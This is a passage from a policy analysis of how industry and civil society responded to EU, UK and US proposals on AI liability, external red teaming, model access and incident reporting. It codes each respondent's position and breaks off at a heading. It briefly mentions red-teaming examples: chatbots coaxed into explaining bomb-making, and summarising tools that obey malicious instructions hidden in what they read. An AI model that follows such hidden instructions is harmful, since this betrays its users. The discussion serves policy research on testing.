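The Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive on the same day, and this one became law, entering into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

The most important change for AI is that software now counts as a product, so the directive holds makers of AI systems strictly liable for defects. CCIA Europe had called a similar approach "disproportionate and ill-suited" to software. BusinessEurope had asked lawmakers to cover only software embedded in physical goods, and to apply the strict regime only to high-risk AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the inclusion of software, to compensation for lost data and psychological harm, and to the presumptions in favour of claimants. AmCham EU's *Statement on the Product Liability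 Directive* (2023) was milder, supporting many of the changes but opposing any reversal of the burden of proof. Lawmakers included software anyway and eased the burden of proof without reversing it.

In the robot case, the parents could now sue the manufacturer, and possibly the supplier of the vision software. They would have to prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect injured the baby, but not that anyone was careless. EUbusiness noted that the proposal also required manufacturers to disclose evidence and eased the burden of proof in complex cases, including those involving AI. The final text kept both provisions.

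But the directive covers only defects in products, so it doesn't help the parents if the robot wasn't defective and the cleaning company supervised it badly. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and loss of data. As Frattone pointed out, it excludes purely financial loss and violations of personality rights. The rejected job applicant would have to rely on national law, as would a shop owner whose window the robot broke. Manufacturers can also escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

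### Why the Commission gave up

After 2022, the European Parliament paused its work on the AI Liability Directive until the AI Act was finished. In July 2024 the Commission sent lawmakers an updated text that, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI. In September 2024 a study for the Parliament recommended that the law also cover general-purpose AI, and perhaps all software. On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the German member in charge of the directive, published a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. He had worried in 2024 about overlap with the product directive, but he saw enough loopholes to continue.

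Eight days later, 12 trade bodies, including CCIA Europe, AmCham EU and the Business Software Alliance, asked the EU to drop the proposal in a joint statement, MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They argued that the new product directive already extended liability to software and AI, and that the EU should test it in practice before adding anything. In earlier submissions, CCIA Europe had opposed that extension and AmCham EU had considered it unnecessary. The argument may still be sound, since the law had changed, but the change in their reasoning suggests that these bodies objected to more liability in general and used whichever reason was available.

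The statement also claimed that the Parliament's research service had confirmed the lack of evidence for a legal gap. The passage it cited, however, was a criticism that the Commission's impact assessment had not made clear how the two directives would interact. That criticism does not show that victims are already covered.

A six-week stakeholder consultation on the proposal opened on 3 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). On 11 February, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It added that it would consider whether to propose something else, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Responses submitted after that announcement came too late to affect the decision. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

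Overlap between the two directives is only part of the explanation. BEUC itself warned in 2022 that two regimes might conflict, and suggested that an ambitious revision of the product directive could solve many of the problems. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called the AI directive premature and unnecessary. Yet the overlap was limited, because the product directive does little about careless deployers, discrimination or harm to businesses. The Commission had also known about the overlap from the start, because it designed the two laws as a package, and it was still updating the AI proposal in July 2024.

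The timing also makes it hard to attribute the withdrawal to industry opposition. CCIA Europe and AmCham EU had opposed new liability rules for years without stopping the Commission. Their January statement came shortly before the withdrawal, but the Commission did not mention it in its stated reason. Their earlier influence is easier to demonstrate, since business opposition helped keep strict liability and a reversed burden of proof out of the 2022 text. That opposition may also have contributed indirectly to the withdrawal, because the resulting cautious proposal disappointed consumer groups and so had fewer committed defenders.

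A change in politics best explains why the Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported for Euractiv that the Commission added the directive to its withdrawal list after an AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation. The speech was probably not decisive on its own. Frattone thought the proposal already had poor prospects, and the Commission had by then made simpler rules and competitiveness a priority. The trade bodies built their statement around the same priorities.

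The official reason, that negotiations would end in deadlock, is plausible but incomplete. Some member states had doubted the need for EU rules since 2022, so agreement would have been difficult. However, the member states' talks had not yet reached deadlock when the Commission made this prediction. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its record of the file, describes the talks as preliminary and notes that Poland, which was chairing them in early 2025, was interested in continuing.

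In April 2025, BEUC and five other organisations, including Mozilla, asked the Commission to start work on a replacement. BEUC's *Joint letter* (2025) describes their minimum demand as liability without proof of fault, which is stricter than anything in the withdrawn proposal.

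## The UK's 2023 white paper consultation

In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the British government proposed to put no new legal duties on companies. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have harm put right. Existing regulators would apply these principles with the powers they already had. The government expected to add one legal duty later, requiring regulators to take the principles into account.

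A firm selling a tool for screening job applications would therefore have had no new obligations. It would have dealt with the data protection and equality regulators as before, and they might have issued guidance on what fairness or transparency means in recruitment.

The consultation closed on 21 June 2023 after 12 weeks. It had 33 questions, including several on legal responsibility and three on foundation models, which are trained on huge amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. None covered incident reporting or giving outsiders access to a model, so respondents could raise those subjects only when answering a broad question, such as which other approaches to governing foundation models would work better.

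### What the government reported

DSIT received 409 written responses and removed 50 that were duplicates, blank or spam, which left 359. It published its findings in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a reply with the same title as the white paper.

| Subject | What DSIT reported |
|---|---|
| Transparency | A majority agreed that it would help if organisations had to make clear when they use AI. Many wanted developers to report what went into a model, such as training data and computing power |
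| Redress | Over half thought people lacked adequate ways to challenge harm from AI or have it put right |
| Legal duty on regulators | Over half agreed that it would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources |
| Legal responsibility | Most did not agree that existing law would allocate it fairly and effectively. Just under a third wanted the government to clarify liability, but there was no clear agreement on who should bear it |
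| Computing power as a measure for deciding which models need rules | Half called it inadequate. Some preferred to judge models by their capabilities and uses |
| Audits and evaluations of foundation models | Respondents thought these would be effective, and some wanted to make them mandatory |

DSIT roughly defined "some" as between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, "a few" as a smaller number, and "many" as a large number but no more than half.

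By that scale, 10 to 20% of respondents who discussed foundation models are coded *supports as binding* for audits and evaluations. DSIT reported no objections, but the question asked for suggestions, so a company that disliked mandatory audits had little reason to mention them. DSIT also did not separate developers' own tests from tests by outsiders, though it found "some support" elsewhere for compulsory third-party audits.

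Many respondents said that complex technical information should go to regulators and independent verifiers rather than the public. Surprisingly, respondents also suggested sharing a model's parameters, including its weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets.

It is less clear that these respondents wanted a legal duty. In DSIT's reply, the question is which further measures "we could require of organisations", but in the version that the Association of Learned and Professional Society Publishers answered, reproduced in ALPSP (2023), it is which other measures "would be appropriate, if any". Someone can think it appropriate to show an auditor a model's weights without wanting a law that compels it. Without the original answers, the safest code for this group is *supports as voluntary*.

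The wording of the first question also differs. DSIT's printed version asks whether labelling the use of AI would "improve" transparency, but ALPSP and the Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation PA consultation response* (2023) both answered a version that asked whether it would "adequately ensure" transparency. A respondent could easily think that labelling would improve transparency without adequately ensuring it.

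On liability, around a quarter of those who suggested improvements said new legislation and powers for regulators would be necessary. Others preferred guidance on how existing law applies. Respondents who discussed foundation models described cases where both the developer and the company using the model were at fault, and nearly a quarter said such models make it hard to tell who is legally responsible.

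Incident reporting hardly came up. The nearest suggestion, from a few respondents, was to monitor models after release.

### Why companies' views are missing from the totals

DSIT did not break down its results by type of respondent. Even a breakdown by category would not have isolated industry's views, because the largest category combined businesses and trade associations with trade unions. Microsoft, for example, would fall into the same group as Equity, the actors' union.

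The overall totals don't show how many respondents in the business category held a given view, even though that category supplied the majority of responses. Suppose it contained 180 of the 359 submissions, the smallest possible majority, and that everyone answered. If 180 respondents, or about half, called computing power an inadequate measure, anywhere from one to all 180 of the business respondents could have agreed, because the other categories could account for up to 179 of those answers. A larger business category would not narrow the range by much. With 220 members, between 41 and 180 of them could have agreed.

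Larger majorities are better evidence of what businesses thought. If three quarters of the 359 agreed with something, at most 89 did not. Even if all 89 were in a business category of 180, the other 91, or just over half, would still have agreed. But no finding on evaluation, access or liability was close to that level, and the only one that DSIT put at "over three quarters" was support for a shared team of AI experts to advise regulators, which would cost companies nothing.

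DSIT's percentages are based on at most 275 of the 359 submissions that remained after cleaning. These were the 209 online survey responses and the 66 emails, out of 150, that followed the questions closely enough to count. DSIT read the other 84 emails for themes but left them out of its figures. Trade bodies and think tanks often write papers with their own structure, so this rule probably excluded some of the most detailed submissions from the count.

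The list of respondents has a similar gap. It covers only the online survey and gives 207 names. The technology trade body techUK says in *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* that it submitted a response, and the employers' organisation CBI and the charity Carnegie UK (2023) published theirs, but none of the three is on the list. Neither is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million enterprises and published its *Response to the UK Consultation* (2023). The minister's foreword states that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the government's approach, but only Microsoft is on the list. The others may have replied by email or told ministers in person.

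Readers cannot match the listed names to answers. According to the Publishers Association, the government promised on the consultation form to publish all respondents and answers, "but not linked together". Anonymity may have encouraged frankness, but a company could also ask for weaker rules without having to defend the request in public.

About 20 of the listed respondents represent or belong to the creative industries, including music labels, publishers, illustrators and journalists. DSIT noted that a number of their responses were identical or very similar and dealt mainly with copyright, and it counted them like any others. These responses help explain the strong demand for disclosure of training data. ALPSP wrote that clear labelling "should be the minimum transparency obligations imposed", and it wanted developers to declare how they had sourced and licensed content. It therefore *supports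 as binding* a duty of disclosure that would apply mostly to other companies.

Some views may also have counted more than once. The Publishers Association appears twice on a list that DSIT had already cleared of duplicates. The CBI drew on techUK as well as its own working group, so a technology firm could in principle have sent its own submission and contributed to both techUK's and the CBI's.

DSIT's main text is also less precise than the annex on individual questions, sometimes in ways that matter:

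- On whether existing law would allocate legal responsibility fairly, the main text reports that a majority disagreed. In the annex, "most" either disagreed or took no side, so those who disagreed may have been a minority.
- On whether the plan struck the right balance between innovation and risk, the main text mentions that half agreed and "some" disagreed. The annex puts disagreement at over a third, about twice what DSIT's definition of "some" allows.

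The first discrepancy makes respondents look more critical of the government's plan than they were, and the second makes them look less critical. This suggests carelessness rather than bias. Anyone quoting only the main text would get both results wrong.

### The roundtables and licensing

Companies had other ways to reach the government. DSIT held 19 roundtables, seven of them with industry, and 28 one-to-one meetings. Its short account of the industry roundtables is one of the few places where it reported business views separately, although it named no speakers.

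Licensing would require developers to get official permission before building or releasing a foundation model. Participants disagreed about whether it would encourage responsible innovation or concentrate power in a few established companies. Some feared that regulation in general would help the market leaders, because smaller firms and open-source developers, who publish their models or code for anyone to use, would find it much harder to comply.

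Respondents disagreed about who should be liable. Some wanted legal responsibility to fall on companies earlier in the supply chain, closer to the model's developer. Others argued that open-source developers cannot foresee everything people will do with published code, and that holding them liable for it would severely limit innovation.

In October 2023, before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, also describes a joint board through which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed such models before release. A licence would be compulsory, so Microsoft *supports as binding* some form of official control over frontier models. How strict that control would be depends on who runs the tests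 and what the licence requires. Microsoft already had a review board, and it could afford a licence more easily than the small firms at the roundtables could.

Its support may still have been sincere. A company that already pays for safety reviews has reason to want its competitors to pay for them too, and the public would benefit if they did. But the example shows that a large developer's support for strict rules is weak evidence of what the wider industry would accept.

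The leading developers made promises on outside testing instead of asking for a law. Around the November 2023 summit, they agreed to give the government's new AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems, and DSIT reported that testing had begun. Under the position codes, they *support as voluntary* both external evaluation and model access. Their pledges do not show whether they would have accepted the same arrangement as a legal duty from which they could not withdraw, and include no commitment on liability.

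Nearly half of the organisations that answered a question on managing risk said they already had their own risk assessment process for AI, and many had based it on best practice in their sector or guidance from trade bodies such as techUK. They asked that any new rules not duplicate or contradict existing ones. This request concerns how a duty is designed and does not amount to opposing it.

The CBI wanted a regime built on innovation, proportionality and coordination, "without compromising safety". "Proportionality", like "appropriate", is too vague to code by itself.

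Hugging Face, whose website hosts openly available AI models, told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that it had no "specific, actionable feedback" to offer on the sections it skipped. Few respondents explain their omissions this explicitly. Hugging Face is therefore coded as *does not address* for any duty in those sections.

Civil society groups questioned the basic design. Carnegie UK began its submission by recalling that it had created the approach behind the Online Safety Bill, in which a regulator enforces a legal duty of care on companies. The white paper proposed nothing comparable for AI. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, wanted a wide range of people to help design the rules and warned against neglecting near-term harms in favour of remote and extreme ones. The academic submission *Response to the UK’s March 2023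 White Paper* (2023) disputed the claim that the five principles would improve on the existing patchwork of laws.

### The reply of February 2024

The government kept its main plan, which was for existing regulators to apply the five principles without a new law, and gave them £10 million to build expertise. But DSIT also went well beyond the original proposal by setting out a case for binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

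It argued that regulating AI by its use does not work for these models. A single flaw can cause harm in hospitals and recruitment at once, and no regulator covers both. The companies that use a model may be unable to detect the flaw, and regulators often struggle to enforce existing rules against its developer.

DSIT illustrated the problem with a hypothetical accountancy firm that buys a tool to shortlist job applicants. The tool discriminates because its foundation model learned from biased employment records. If an applicant brought a discrimination claim, the accountancy firm would usually be liable under equality law, and the company that made the tool would be liable only in limited circumstances. The foreign developer of the model might not be liable at all, although it was better placed than the firm to prevent the discrimination. DSIT presented this mainly as an obstacle to business,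 because companies may avoid AI if they are liable for other people's mistakes.

The new duties might cover transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance, or steps to prevent misuse and bias. DSIT also saw an "emerging consensus" on exploring tests of the most powerful models before release. It was considering permits and licences, although only a handful of respondents had suggested them when asked about legal responsibility. It made no proposal on liability but asked whether civil or criminal law needed updating.

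DSIT suggested using both computing power and capability tests to decide which developers to cover. Half of respondents had called computing power an inadequate measure. DSIT accepted that it was imperfect but kept it because some controls may have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do, when computing power is one of the few things a regulator can measure.

The government would legislate only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It would also have to be confident that a law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition. Companies could therefore help delay a binding law by cooperating voluntarily, which gave them a reason to make and keep promises.

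DSIT said it was exploring rules for foundation models in response to "repeated calls" for them. The submissions probably contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other events between the white paper and the reply. The government had held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models, and its own analysis had found gaps in regulators' powers.

The government did not base its decisions on the level of support alone. Over half of respondents thought a legal duty on regulators would help, but the government postponed it, acknowledging concerns that a rushed duty could disrupt innovation. Over three quarters favoured the shared team of experts, but DSIT replaced it with the £10 million fund after regulators said they needed skills specific to their own fields. Licensing had far fewer advocates but remained an option.

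The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, welcomed part of the change. In its statement on the reply (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024), associate director Michael Birtwistle credited the government with strengthening an "initially light-touch approach" in response to general-purpose AI.

### From a promised bill to international principles

DSIT had promised an update on developers' duties by the end of 2024, but the Conservative government lost power that July. The new Labour government had a manifesto commitment on the safe development and use of frontier models and promised a bill. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation on this bill had reportedly slipped into the following year. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".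 The witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

Pressure for a wider law came from Parliament. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator after taking more than 70 pieces of written evidence. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. The government had already accepted in its 2023 white paper that legal responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to reduce the risk, but the committee found that the law still did not target the companies that create AI systems.

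The committee made 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence on developers as well as deployers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In the same month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

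The government missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the human rights committee. Campaigners complained in an open letter, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), and asked for mandatory obligations on everyone involved in developing and using AI. When ministers replied on 20 November, they emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, much as their predecessors had in 2023.

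Ten days later Burnham went further on substance but not on legislation. He told a committee of senior MPs that people must remain in control of AI and offered four principles for an international agreement. Byrne (2026), one of the MPs present, published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. It includes demands for rapid reporting of incidents and for checks by independent experts who might work inside the laboratories. The 2023 consultation had not put either demand to companies.

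| Duty | White paper, March 2023 | Reply, February 2024 | Prime minister's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation and model access | No duty proposed | Voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute; further testing before release under study | Independent experts should check how developers manage risks |
| Incident reporting | Not among the questions | Not among the examples of possible duties | Developers should report incidents rapidly |
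| Liability | Asked whether existing law allocates responsibility fairly | Under study | Not among the four principles |
| Legal force | None on companies | Binding duties possible later | None yet |

Burnham said that the principles drew on conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed. That would be a change from 2023, when the companies supported a plan that required nothing new of them. But this is the prime minister's account, and it does not specify which legal duties each company would accept. A company may also welcome independent checks but still want to control what the checkers publish. Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

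Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to reach an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. A cyber security bill before Parliament would let ministers add some requirements, though he acknowledged that it does not fully address AI's wider problems. In early December 2026, the government still had no timetable for a dedicated AI bill.

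## US Commerce Department requests on testing and reporting, 2023 to 2025

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, requested comments on audits and other ways to hold AI developers to account. It received more than 1,450. According to *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an analysis by Imbue, an AI company that had itself commented, 52 came from corporations, 31 from industry groups, 76 from non-profits and 27 from academic groups, and individuals sent nearly all the others. Corporations and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. The NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 moved some way towards the non-profits' position by recommending that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed,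 and that the government track incidents better. The NTIA cannot impose such duties itself.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" and gave work to two other Commerce agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance, was to produce voluntary testing guidelines for companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, was to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

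One order thus produced both voluntary guidance and a compulsory duty, so we can compare how industry responded to each. Developers would have to report the results of certain safety tests, and NIST was to write the guidance for those tests. A company commenting on the guidance in early 2024 could therefore expect parts of it to later become a reporting duty.

### What companies told NIST about testing

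NIST (2023) published its request for information on 21 December and set a deadline of 2 February 2024. NIST's list of comments has 242 entries, including 13 anonymous ones and a joint submission from 20 states. One of the main subjects was red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave, much as an attacker would, for example by persuading a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. A company can use its own staff or outsiders as testers.

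OpenAI already used outside testers and recommended the practice. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) explains that the company recruits experts in many fields and has given them versions of its models with unfinished safety measures, which lets them see what a model can do before any filter hides it. But OpenAI selects the testers, decides when to bring them in and publishes the key findings itself. In 2020 it suggested to the European Commission that an international body make spot checks on AI systems. Its reply to NIST proposed no such body, though OpenAI hoped that NIST and its new AI Safety Institute would lead further research into dangerous capabilities.

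Microsoft (2024) was more reserved about outside testing. It wrote that red teaming should not be seen as "a universal requirement" and that each organisation should set its own criteria for when to use it. It added that reviews by outsiders "may or may not require red teaming". Microsoft requires "internal, independent red teaming" of its high-risk systems, usually by having the red team report to a different executive from the product team. This protects testers from a manager who wants to launch on time but not from the company itself, so it would not count as external evaluation.

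Microsoft wanted outside help with testing it could not easily do itself. It proposed a partnership with government on biological and nuclear weapons risks, because few people know enough about both AI and these weapons, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. It also thought that specialised third parties might have to do all the testing for child sexual abuse material, because the law restricts who may handle such material.

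Microsoft's submission, one of the few to give a price, put a typical red-teaming exercise led by outside experts at $25,000 to $75,000. It cited no source for the figure, and Tran and colleagues found that business commenters supplied less evidence than others in comments of equal length. If the estimate is roughly right, cost is a good reason not to demand outside testing of every small product, but a poor reason to exempt the leading developers, for whom such a sum is trivial. OpenAI warned that studies with human participants need a "considerable budget", but it was describing its own large experiment on biological weapons, a much more demanding kind of test.

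Microsoft also argued that there was no widely accepted way to prove that a test of an AI system measures what it is supposed to measure, and that a model may do well on a public test because the questions were in its training data. One set of questions also cannot serve every product. Microsoft compared a tool that summarises sales tables with one that summarises emails. Both might obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but no single input would make sense to both, so a tester would have to write separate attacks.

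The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose European office had opposed the EU's liability proposals, similarly told NIST that more research was needed because evaluation of generative AI had "not yet reached a point at which good benchmarking is available" (CCIA, 2024). That was a reasonable description of the field in early 2024. It is an argument for caution about pass marks and for more research, which both organisations requested. It is not an argument against letting outsiders run the tests, because the tests have the same weaknesses when developers run them.

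The software trade body BSA explicitly favored in-house testing, and its recommendations included "promoting internal red teaming for high-risk AI systems" (BSA, 2024). BSA argued that because red teaming can expose confidential information, policies should acknowledge that it "can be performed internally". Confidentiality is a real concern, but contracts and secure facilities can often address it, and OpenAI was already giving outsiders access to unreleased models. Microsoft is a member of BSA, so its submission and BSA's are not entirely independent evidence of what the industry wants.

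BSA's examples of "high-risk" systems were those that decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. A general chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon does not obviously fit that description, although BSA referred elsewhere to systems that pose "significant risks". A government that adopted the narrower wording could require tests of recruitment software but not of the most capable models.

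Other trade bodies focused on the form of the guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5, and 11* warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach" and asked NIST to build on its existing voluntary risk management framework. ITI, which represents technology companies, pointed out that its members were using that framework.

Anthropic had taken the strictest position of any developer discussed here when it answered the NTIA in June 2023. Anthropic (2023) asked the government to "mandate external red teaming" before a model's release, by either a central body such as NIST or independent researchers. It wanted auditors who understood machine learning, could protect valuable secrets and would work quickly enough not to harm American competitiveness. These conditions limit who can be an auditor but keep the testing requirement.

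A year later Anthropic's language was softer. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reported that the company now wanted policymakers to fund and "encourage" third-party red teaming. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but the setting may also explain the difference. The NTIA had asked about accountability, whereas the later recommendations came at the end of a blog post about how to do red teaming.

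Meta was also supportive, though less specific. In its March 2024 response to a separate NTIA request about models that anyone can download, Meta (2024) said it "strongly" supported the work of NIST and others on evaluations and on "processes for external validation, such as red-teaming". It wanted the results to guide companies on "whether we decide to release certain models", but the decision would remain with the company.

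Research groups paid more attention to what outside testers would need. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) that these testers have "sufficient access, independence, expertise, and resources". In GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*, researchers called for evaluations and red teaming throughout a model's development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked in *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) for criteria to define an unacceptable risk. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, appealed to companies' own interests. It expected that regulation would follow once safety problems arose, and that firms would then have to retrofit their products.

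| Respondent | Answering | Position | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NIST, 2024 | Invites outside experts it selects and gives them early versions | External evaluation and model access: *supports as voluntary* |
| Microsoft | NIST, 2024 | Each firm should decide when red teaming is needed | External evaluation: *supports as voluntary* |
| Anthropic | NTIA, 2023 | Outside red teaming should be compulsory before release | External evaluation: *supports as binding* |
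| Meta | NTIA, 2024 | Backs work on external validation to inform its own decisions | External evaluation: *supports as voluntary* |
| BSA | NIST, 2024 | Any policy on red teaming should accept in-house tests | External evaluation: *asks to narrow* |
| CCIA | NIST, 2024 | Wants more research because evaluation methods are immature | In-house evaluation: *supports as voluntary* |
| IAPS | NIST, 2024 | Outsiders need enough access and independence | External evaluation and model access: *supports as voluntary* |
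| GovAI researchers | NIST, 2024 | Test throughout development | In-house evaluation: *supports as voluntary* |
| Future of Life Institute | NIST, 2024 | Define which risks are unacceptable | In-house evaluation: *supports as voluntary* |

OpenAI and IAPS are both coded as voluntary support, because a bare endorsement in reply to a request for information counts only as that. But they differed on who should control the test. OpenAI described a system in which the developer grants access on its own terms, while IAPS wanted guidance to set a minimum level of access and independence.

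The leading developers soon accepted some government testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were voluntary, like the promises companies had made to the British institute the previous autumn.

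### Incidents and software flaws

Developers paid less attention to incident reporting. NIST had asked about it, as comments from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, show. They follow the topics NIST listed and include criteria for defining "an error, incident, or negative impact". OpenAI chose to discuss only evaluations, red teaming and the labelling of AI-generated media, so it is coded *does not address* for incident reporting, although it had an opportunity to raise the subject that respondents to the British white paper did not.

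Microsoft recommended that companies report security flaws in public AI systems through the existing channels for software, in which a researcher tells the maker about a flaw privately and the two agree when to publish it. Microsoft was supporting a voluntary practice, which covers many near misses because a researcher can report a flaw before anyone exploits it. But the channels were designed for security. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, there may be no software flaw to report, and Microsoft acknowledged that other kinds of harm had no comparably established system.

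An earlier comment to the NTIA, which Imbue quoted, helps explain why companies may be wary of a legal duty. In it, Johnson & Johnson preferred rules that reward firms for finding and fixing errors ("find-and-fix") to rules that punish them for what they discover ("find-and-fine"). The concern is reasonable, because a company that is fined for every error it discovers is better off not looking for errors. But lawmakers can avoid this problem by penalising firms for hiding incidents instead of for reporting them, so the concern is a better argument for designing a reporting duty carefully than for rejecting one.

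In spring 2024, NIST published several drafts and said that responses to its request had "informed" three of them, including a generative AI companion to its risk framework (NIST, 2024). The notice announcing the drafts did not link particular passages to particular comments, and the request had contained no earlier draft to compare the new ones with.

### The guidance on misuse

On 26 July 2024, NIST released a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), guidance for developers written by its AI Safety Institute. The order uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for a powerful general model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The draft advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the risk, decide whether release was safe, watch for misuse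 afterwards and be open about what they found.

Researchers at Stanford University supported the draft overall, calling its recommendations "useful and actionable" (Stanford HAI, 2024). IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended wider use of red teams before release and fuller guidance on gathering and sharing information about misuse after release.

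The main objection came from supporters of open models. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, complained that the draft suited "a few companies centralizing AI development" and asked NIST to make it work for open-source projects and universities too. The think tank TechFreedom said more bluntly, in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, that the draft ignored the benefits of open source altogether.

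Their complaint has a technical basis. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see suspicious requests, block a user or withdraw the model. If a university publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. The university cannot monitor those users or recall the copies, so it could not follow advice on responding to misuse in the way a closed developer can. Critics of open release would argue from the same facts that a developer has more reason to test thoroughly before release if it cannot correct a mistake afterward.

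As a solution, TechFreedom proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. The NTIA had used this approach in a report on open models. OpenAI favoured a similar principle in its February submission and described an experiment that applied it. OpenAI randomly assigned biology experts and students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 did slightly better on tasks related to making a biological threat, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

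The comparison is sensible because information that anyone can find with a search engine should not count against a model. But if testers compare each new open model with existing open models, every release may seem to add little even when the total increase over several years is large. OpenAI's study avoided this problem by using a control group without any AI.

In January 2025 NIST published a second draft that was closer to what these critics wanted. It put more weight on marginal risk, explained how its advice could apply to open models, and gave more detail on evaluations and on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It also extended the guidance to other firms in the supply chain, such as those that host or adapt someone else's model. The marginal-risk approach would make it easier for the developer of a modest open model to justify doing less. The changes are close to what Mozilla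 and TechFreedom had asked for, so their comments, or similar ones, probably had some effect. The NTIA's report would have pushed NIST in the same direction.

In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, accepted the revised draft's focus on misuse but asked for a companion document on dangers from the model itself, such as people losing control of it.

The guidance was voluntary, but respondents had good reason to care about its wording. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a guide to a later NIST request, notes that a published NIST standard is likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. Government buyers and insurers may also adopt it. A developer that skipped a recommended test could then have trouble defending itself in court, even though no law required the test.

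Liability was therefore a background issue in a process formally about testing. In the earlier NTIA docket, Senator Richard Durbin had argued that accountability must include the possibility of lawsuits and that strict liability might sometimes be appropriate. Imbue agreed that making companies answer for the consequences of their products was "a much more powerful restraint" than requiring an audit. It counted 20 corporations, including itself, that used the phrase "risk-based" about regulation, and was the only one to oppose the approach. It objected that risk-based rules favour companies' internal assessments over people's right to sue.

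NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-1, though the evidence is not conclusive. It still listed the guidance among its reference documents for a request on AI agents that closed in March 2026, and Wallsten and Oh Lam's guide, published that June, linked to the original July 2024 draft. If no final version exists, the open-model advocates won only a better draft.

### The compulsory reporting rule

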